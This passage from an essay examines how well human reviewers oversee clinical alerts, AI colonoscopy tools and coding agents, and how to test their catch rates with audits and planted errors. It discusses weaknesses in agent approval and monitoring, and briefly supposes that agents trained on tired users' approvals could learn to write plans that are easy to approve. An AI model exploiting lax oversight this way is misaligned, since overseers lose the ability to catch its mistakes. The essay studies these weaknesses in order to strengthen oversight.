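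Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found a similar spread across 23 studies, with raters judging anywhere from 0% to 95% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate. The range for drug-allergy overrides was higher, at 63.4% to 100%, so a hospital that wants to cut alerts might reasonably start with allergy alerts. It would have to be careful, though, because an allergy alert that is nearly always wrong can still prevent a death.

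### Is it fatigue?

People often blame alert fatigue when they hear that doctors dismiss 90% of alerts. Researchers have proposed several ways that too many alerts could lead clinicians to neglect important ones. Reading alerts takes effort, and an overloaded doctor will start to skim. Doctors can also stop noticing pop-ups that they see repeatedly. Or a doctor who has seen many false alarms may stop trusting the system.

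Distrust, unlike the other two, can be a reasonable conclusion from experience. It becomes dangerous when a correct alert looks like the fifty wrong ones before it. A hospital could deal with overload by showing fewer alerts of every kind, but to regain trust it would have to remove the wrong ones.

The 2024 meta-analysis found high override rates even after adjustments that significantly reduced the number of alerts. This suggests that volume isn't the only cause, although the remaining alerts may still have been mostly irrelevant.

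Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses, which requires someone to judge whether responses are appropriate. Only three of the 22 reviews they examined reported whether overrides were appropriate. A hospital that used the measure would also have to rule out other causes of a decline.

Suppose doctors respond appropriately to 80% of alerts in the first two months after a hospital introduces them. If the figure drops to 60% by the summer and stays there, with the same staff, patients and alerts, fatigue is a plausible explanation. If it drops during a winter flu outbreak and then recovers, workload is the more likely cause.

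Ray and colleagues call their proposal hypothetical, and it would be hard to carry out because a hospital needs a baseline from before its doctors got tired of the alerts. Leuven introduced its interaction alerts in 2009, so any fatigue there may have begun before some of its doctors started practising. The hospital could follow new recruits from their first day, but their growing experience could hide a decline in attention.

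Comparing types of alert can also be informative, since fatigue should affect them all. In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode 85% of suggestions to switch to a drug on the preferred list but only 29% of warnings about duplicate drugs. They overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts, and raters judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians who had stopped paying attention would probably not have distinguished so sharply between types. The clinicians in this study may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions. If so, the hospital should make the severity clearer, since showing fewer interaction alerts might leave out a dangerous combination.

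The overrides in an intensive-care study from Poly and colleagues' review look more like alert fatigue. Clinicians overrode about 80% of allergy alerts, 82% of dose alerts and 87% of interaction alerts. Raters considered 83% of the allergy overrides and 85% of the dose overrides appropriate, but none of the interaction overrides. So the clinicians seem to have dismissed alerts at about the same rate whether or not they deserved attention. But the 0% could also mean that the raters were unusually strict about interactions, and Poly and colleagues don't list the criteria the raters used.

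### Alerts can help even if doctors override most of them

An alert system can be useful even when doctors override most of its alerts. At the first clinic in the invented example, doctors override 90% of alerts and still correct 90 dangerous prescriptions a year. In a survey at Leuven, 84 of 173 doctors said an interaction alert had led them to change a prescription in the past three months. But only about a tenth of the doctors who received the survey answered it, and they may have been the ones who cared most about alerts.

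*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* is a review of 69 studies. Alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them. Interaction alerts helped in only 5 of the 10 studies that tested them separately, compared with 6 of 7 for alerts that checked a dose against a normal range and 9 of 11 for alerts based on laboratory results.

Most of this evidence is low quality. Eight of 13 randomised trials found a benefit, versus 50 of 56 studies that compared prescribing before and after a change or tracked it over time. Only 12 of those 56 accounted for seasonal changes. These counts also don't measure the size of the benefit.

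Of the 11 studies that reported patient outcomes, seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls or shorter stays in intensive care. One trial tested an alert that doctors could hardly override, meant to stop them prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. The alert worked, but the trial ended early. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and others came off warfarin by mistake. A hospital that tried to lower its override rate by making overrides difficult could cause the same problems.

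### Colonoscopy without the AI

Even clinicians who use a system sensibly may lose skill after months of relying on it, which would make them worse at noticing when it is wrong. Bainbridge warned of the same problem in plant operators. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence that using AI had reduced clinical skill.

That study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of patients prevent more cancers. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Whether they used it depended on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

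Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for age and sex made little difference. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

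When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also a lower rate than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had got worse and the AI made up only part of the loss. If they are right, trials that compare colonoscopy with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit, because using AI has already made the doctors worse at working without it.

Something else may have lowered detection on both kinds of day. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers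 an important omission. Zhou also thinks that differences between the two groups of patients probably remain after the adjustments.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that a general drift over time is unlikely, because the skills of such experienced doctors wouldn't change much in a few months. But that is also a reason to doubt that the AI eroded their skills so quickly. A drop in attention is easier to believe, and it might be reversed much faster than a loss of skill. Doctors who are used to a machine pointing out growths may look less carefully when it is off, and Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused.

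Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other things, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel wall. This would be harmless if hospitals preserved the skills needed when the AI fails, for example through regular practice without it. The letter gives no evidence that the Polish doctors had improved at anything else. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their own work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials.

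A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. The inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then dropped to 36.3% after losing it. After adjustment, their rate without the AI was no better or worse at the end than at the start.

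The trial is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a decline somewhat smaller than the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The two studies also measured different things, since not every polyp is an adenoma. The Norwegian doctors had lost the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors knew it would soon be back on, which may have made it easier for them to relax.

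*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, reports that a third study, by Okumura and colleagues in Japan, found no decline in unassisted detection over three years and improvement among doctors who were already good at it. That study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. AI might make experienced endoscopists worse, but only one study, which is contested, supports this, and two others found no decline.

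All three studies measured how doctors perform without AI. To judge doctors as reviewers, a hospital would need to know how often they find growths that the AI misses while they are using it. A doctor could perform well without AI and still look less carefully when it is on.

### After the launch

A hospital can notice a decline like this only if it keeps checking after it starts using a system. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the studies had involved doctors in development and testing, but none described a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch.

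Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" once software goes live, but this finding doesn't support so strong a claim. Researchers who write up a launch may not mention what the hospital did later, and doctors can oversee a system informally, though informal oversight is unlikely to produce the records a hospital would need to calculate a catch rate. Yesil also doesn't name the review, so readers can't easily check how it chose the 12 studies.

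### Agents that ask permission

AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only giving advice, often ask a person for permission before acting. Anthropic's Claude Code long did this by default before running commands on a user's computer. Approving a request, like overriding an alert, is usually the quickest way to dismiss an interruption and carry on, even though approving accepts the software's proposed action and overriding rejects its recommendation.

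A high approval rate is therefore as ambiguous as a high override rate. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a user who reads every request carefully will approve 99% of them, and a user who approves without reading will approve 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The rate could have risen because the agent became more trustworthy or because its users became less careful.

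Anthropic thinks many users approve requests reflexively, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. It points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, but users can reject a plan because they want something different, without having spotted a danger.

Studies that plant errors provide better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

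About 17% of testers caught a dangerous command that came early in a session, and about 5% caught one that came after 50 or more requests. Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue by a similar fall from a baseline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

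The results also show that the testers would add little to the automated check, which would have blocked most of the dangerous commands they caught. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or 5%. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

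Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and its testers had little reason to be careful because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. A developer whose company's database was at stake might well read more closely. In an earlier article, Anthropic was more cautious about auto mode, which at the time missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. It called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

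Anthropic has nonetheless made auto mode the default on most of its plans, so software now does much of the reviewing that users were previously asked to do. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Users might give review requests more attention if they were rare, but people who seldom review anything may also be less prepared to do it well.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

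Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies build agents makes people worse at overseeing them. In their account, users have to get a job done and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Because the agent does the work, users also get less practice at the skills needed to spot its mistakes.

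Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse, though they don't show that this has happened. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent did well, but a tired user may approve a plan because it is short and confident. If the developer trains the next version on such approvals, that version may learn to write plans that are easy to approve, which would encourage users to read even less.

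The argument combines two problems that need different evidence. There is good reason to think that people stop paying attention when they have to approve one request after another, though Anthropic's figures can't show exactly how fast. There is much less evidence that they lose skill, as the colonoscopy studies illustrate. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity, but that doesn't show that a programmer can no longer recognise a dangerous command. The distinction matters because a break might restore attention but wouldn't restore a skill lost through months without practice.

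Mitchell and colleagues recommend ways to protect reviewers' attention and skill. To keep reviewers attentive, developers could ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and group related actions so that users can review them together. Employers could enforce breaks and rotate staff between tasks. To keep their skills, people would regularly do the work without AI. Employers should also avoid choosing reviewers who benefit when the output is approved, or setting productivity targets that penalise reviewers for checking carefully.

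Grouping actions fits with Anthropic's finding that users reject plans far more often than single commands. But an agent may not stick to the plan its user approved, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. They also recommend having users record their own view before seeing the agent's, but this had no obvious effect on the catch rate in the heart-sound experiment.

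One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as it works. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough to systems that keep changing. This is plausible, but Penda's clinicians in Kenya changed how they responded to alerts within months, once managers coached them.

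Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and activity logs would help, but a person still has to read them, and a user who has stopped reading one-line requests is unlikely to study a log. This weakens the objection that such tools would solve the problem.

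## How to test oversight as it is practised

Override rates, approval rates and activity logs come from reviewers' ordinary work, but they don't show how many harmful outputs reviewers let through. To find out, a hospital or developer has to set up a comparison, plant errors or check a sample of finished decisions.

| Design | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, person alone and both together | Whether the model helps the person, and whether the person improves on the model | Behaviour under ordinary workload, if the test takes place in a laboratory |
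| Seeded errors in ordinary work | The catch rate for the kinds of error planted | Errors nobody thought to plant |
| Shadow mode | The model's errors, and what people decide without its advice | How people respond to the advice |
| Audit of a random sample of decisions | Harmful outputs that reviewers accepted, and sound ones they rejected | Errors the auditors can't recognise either |
| Outcome trial | Whether patients do better | Which part of the system made the difference |

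In the three-way comparison, a doctor who has just judged a case alone will remember it, so different doctors should see each case with and without the model. The people who grade the decisions shouldn't know which group each decision came from.

Shadow mode can serve as a control, as it did in Kenya. A hospital that runs a model in shadow mode before launch also collects real errors, which it can later plant to test its reviewers.

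Outcome trials measure what patients care about most, but they need a great many patients to detect a small improvement. Korom and colleagues report that, in follow-up calls, 3.8% of the Kenyan patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. If that difference is real, a trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if it randomised clinicians instead of patients.

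### Checking what reviewers accept

A hospital that audits only overridden outputs will learn how often its doctors reject good advice, but not how much bad advice they accept. In a hypothetical example, doctors accept 9,500 outputs and override 500. Auditors check a random sample of 300 accepted outputs and find 3 harmful ones, which suggests about 95 among all 9,500. They also check all 500 overrides and find that 100 of them stopped a harmful output. The hospital can therefore estimate, without planting any errors, that its doctors caught about 100 of 195 harmful outputs, or 51%.

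The estimate is rough because the sample contained only 3 harmful outputs. The 95% confidence interval for the harmful share of accepted outputs runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%, so the catch rate could be from 27% to 76%.

Penda, the Kenyan clinic network, audited an earlier version of its tool. Its quality team compared the clinician's notes before the advice, the advice itself and the final notes in 100 random cases. The team found no unsafe advice in the 99 cases with enough information to judge. This is encouraging, but the true rate of unsafe advice could still be as high as 3%.

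Auditors can also make the same mistakes as the reviewers they check. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for AI judges, models that grade another AI system's output. They want clinicians to examine a random sample of the cases where a judge and another reviewer agree, as well as the cases where they disagree, because both may have made the same error. Examining only the disagreements would save time but miss these shared errors. Similarly, when a doctor accepts a model's advice, both can be wrong.

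They also want teams to hide the judge's verdict from the auditors, who might otherwise follow it, as radiologists followed wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment. For the same reason, someone auditing a doctor's decisions should assess each AI output before learning whether the doctor accepted it.

A high rate of agreement with clinicians can hide the failures that matter. In an example Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed, 5 of 100 notes are unsafe because they leave out an instruction to seek emergency care. One judge passes all 100 notes. Another flags the 5 unsafe notes and 5 safe ones. Both judges agree with the clinicians on 95 notes, but the first misses every unsafe one. In a real evaluation they cite, AI judges passed 89–100% of the answers on children's care that physicians had rated unsafe.

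Random sampling is especially important when people see only what software has flagged. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. Reviewers can't learn from those 50 how many dangerous transcripts the monitors failed to flag, however carefully they read.

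An audit can also record how long errors last, since an error corrected within an hour will usually do less harm than one that lasts a month. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies randomly sample AI-generated work and track what kind of human review each item had, what defects people found and how long it took to find them.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

Many airports already plant errors in ordinary work. Their X-ray systems use *threat image projection*, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added a fake. If it had, the screener has to examine the bag again without the fake, in case there is also a real threat.

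Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. The system added fakes to 2.9% of bags. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the fakes also tended to find more of the real items, so the scores measure something useful. But the screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fakes, so a screener's score probably overstates the share of real threats they would find.

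Some fakes may be too easy because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found visible flaws in about one image in six, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimated that the miss rate at the airport they studied would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8% if every fake lined up properly, so this flaw probably explains little of the gap.

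Familiarity with the stored images might explain more of it. Buser and colleagues found that scores at the airport they studied rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the images. The airport also had no usable false-alarm figures, so screeners could have raised their scores just by pressing the button more often.

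### Rare errors are easier to miss

Airports plant fake threats partly because people miss more threats when there are few to find. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were "disturbingly poor" at detecting the rarest items. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes an experiment in which real screeners spotted threats better when there were many, and kept doing better for a while after threats became rare again.

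The effect also appeared at a Boston hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 15 of the cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But a hospital that had tested its radiologists only in the laboratory would have greatly underestimated how many cancers they missed in the clinic.

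*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but they didn't reliably get worse at telling targets from other things. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the true average effect may be smaller than the published one. Still, if errors are rare in practice, a test that includes many of them could give misleading figures for both the catch rate and the rate of wrong rejections.

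Most of this research concerns images, and people may behave differently when they read a model's prose, though they don't necessarily do better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

### Planting errors in a clinic

A hospital that plants errors should first grade them by the harm they would do if nobody corrected them. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians graded real errors in AI-written notes this way, on a scale from 0 to 5. The hospital can then report a catch rate for each grade, so that a high overall rate doesn't hide a failure to catch dangerous errors.

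The most plausible errors are ones the model has made. An invented error has to be consistent with the text around it. If someone changes a daily dose but forgets to change the number of tablets, a reviewer may notice the contradiction without realising that the dose is dangerous.

The set of planted errors should also include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were pieces of information Litvak had deleted. The physicians in the message study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not share this weakness, but a hospital would have to plant some omissions to find out.

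Seeded errors should ideally be as rare as real ones. If 1% of a model's outputs are harmful, even one seeded error per hundred outputs doubles the number of errors reviewers see. Evans and colleagues roughly tripled the share of cases with cancer, from 0.3% to 1%, and considered this too small a change to affect the radiologists. Airports raise the rate much more because they use fake threats to keep screeners attentive as well as to test them.

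Planting errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate can change that rate. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for two rare letters on a screen and added extra trials that always contained one of them. For the letter that appeared in most of the extra trials, the students' detection rate on the ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter it rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. A hospital that plants mostly overdoses might therefore make its doctors better at catching overdoses and little else. Any improvement might also disappear when the planting stops, so a catch rate measured during the test might not apply afterwards.

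Frequent seeded errors can also make reviewers too suspicious, as Bainbridge feared. Chen and Howe added simulated tumours to raise the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, participants found more of the ordinary tumours but also gave more false alarms. The participants weren't radiologists, but a hospital should still watch for this trade-off.

A planted error must never reach a patient. Evans and colleagues gave their test cases invented names and record numbers and blocked them from official reporting. When a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on a test case, the researchers revealed that it was a test. This approach works for images or messages that doctors review away from the patient.

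In a hospital, a planted error would have to be in advice about a real patient. If the doctor accepted that advice, the software would need to hold the order immediately, reveal the test and show the model's real output so the doctor could decide again. If the software lost its connection, it would have to cancel the order. Hospitals should probably not plant errors in emergencies, since even a short delay could hurt someone.

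### How many errors are enough?

A test with 50 errors, like the earlier one that put the catch rate between 28% and 54%, is large enough to disprove a developer's claim of 90% but too small to show whether a new screen has raised the rate from 40% to 50%.

A perfect score is less reassuring than it looks. If reviewers miss a share m of errors, their chance of catching 60 in a row is

(1 − m)^60.

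This chance falls to 5% when m is about 4.9%. If reviewers catch all sixty errors, the upper limit on their miss rate is therefore about 5%, with 95% confidence. As a shortcut, the upper limit after a perfect score is roughly 3 divided by the number of errors tested.

| Seeded errors, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits assume that the catches are independent. Sixty catches by one careful doctor prove little about that doctor's colleagues.

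Testing quickly becomes impractical when errors are rare and severe. Suppose a model produces a million outputs a year, and 100 of them (one in 10,000) could kill someone. If reviewers catch all 60 seeded errors, the hospital still can't rule out that 5 potentially fatal outputs a year will get through. To lower that to 1 a year, reviewers would need to catch 300 in a row. Planting 300 would take three years if the hospital kept seeded errors as rare as real ones, and few models stay in use that long.

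A hospital can't plant serious errors as rarely as they really occur and also measure precisely how often reviewers catch them. It could plant them more often, treat the resulting catch rate as optimistic, and use software to block the errors it can recognise.

Scores for individual reviewers require a lot of data too, so seeded errors are better for judging a team than for judging its members. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with personal consequences, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching 0.8 took about 210 fakes on average. A doctor who reviews 20 outputs a day, with one in a hundred seeded, would see only about 50 seeded errors in a working year.

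### What a risk report should state

A buyer needs the test results and enough detail to judge whether they apply to its own setting. The entries below are invented, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Harmful outputs before review | 12 of 1,000, or 1.2% (0.7% to 2.1%) |
| Catch rate, severe errors | 48 of 60, or 80% (68% to 88%) |
| Catch rate, moderate errors | 20 of 50, or 40% (28% to 54%) |
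| Sound outputs wrongly rejected | 16 of 400, or 4% (2% to 6%) |
| Time per item | Median of 40 seconds |
| Workload | 60 outputs per doctor per shift, nights included |
| Reviewers | 22 ward doctors, 9 of them newly qualified |
| When to repeat the test | After any change to the model, the interface or staffing, and at least once a year |

The report should also identify the exact model version and instructions. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that a vendor can update the model behind an AI judge without changing the product's name, and the same could happen with a model that gives advice. They also want developers of AI judges to set the required level of performance before the test, which would stop anyone from deciding afterwards that 40% is good enough.

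A buyer can use time and workload to help recognise review that exists only on paper. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the median review time with the time available, and the override rate with the model's measured error rate. If 2% of a model's outputs are wrong and a reviewer never overrides any, the reviewer isn't really reviewing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also proposes testing whether reviewers have the authority and evidence they need, and analysing afterwards whether they were able to change outcomes.

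### Cost, consent and gaming

An audit of 300 accepted outputs at five minutes each takes 25 hours of expert time, which a large hospital could probably spare a few times a year. But a small clinic that reviews 20 outputs a day and plants one error per hundred needs 300 working days to plant 60 errors, and the model will probably have changed by then. Several clinics could pool their results, but they would have to assume that their reviewers perform similarly.

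Reviewers may reasonably object to secret tests. Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra images because they thought nobody could deceive professional radiologists in practice. Evans and colleagues found a good compromise, in which radiologists agreed in writing to take part but didn't know which cases were tests. None reported recognising one.

People may work more carefully when they know they are being watched. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, Miyazaki filmed people as they searched. Becker and colleagues report that this improved detection overall but didn't reduce the effect of rarity. A short, announced test will therefore probably overestimate the catch rate. Permanent testing reduces this problem because reviewers work under the same conditions all year, as airport screeners do.

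Reviewers can also end up aiming for a high catch rate instead of careful review. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on fake threats. Doctors judged the same way might memorise the planted errors or reject anything doubtful. Using new errors makes memorising harder, and counting wrong rejections shows whether doctors are being too cautious.

Developers can cause the same problem unintentionally. Abou Mrad and colleagues explain that if a team keeps choosing the version an AI judge scores highest, it may select for errors the judge misses. In one study they cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge but by only 13.1 according to another. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

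If a hospital redesigned its screens until doctors caught more seeded errors, the screens could similarly end up working well only for those errors. The hospital could check by auditing real outputs at random or by using errors that played no part in the redesign. Abou Mrad and colleagues want a similar separation between the scores that guide a change and the evidence for it, though they acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether their requirements are feasible and beneficial.
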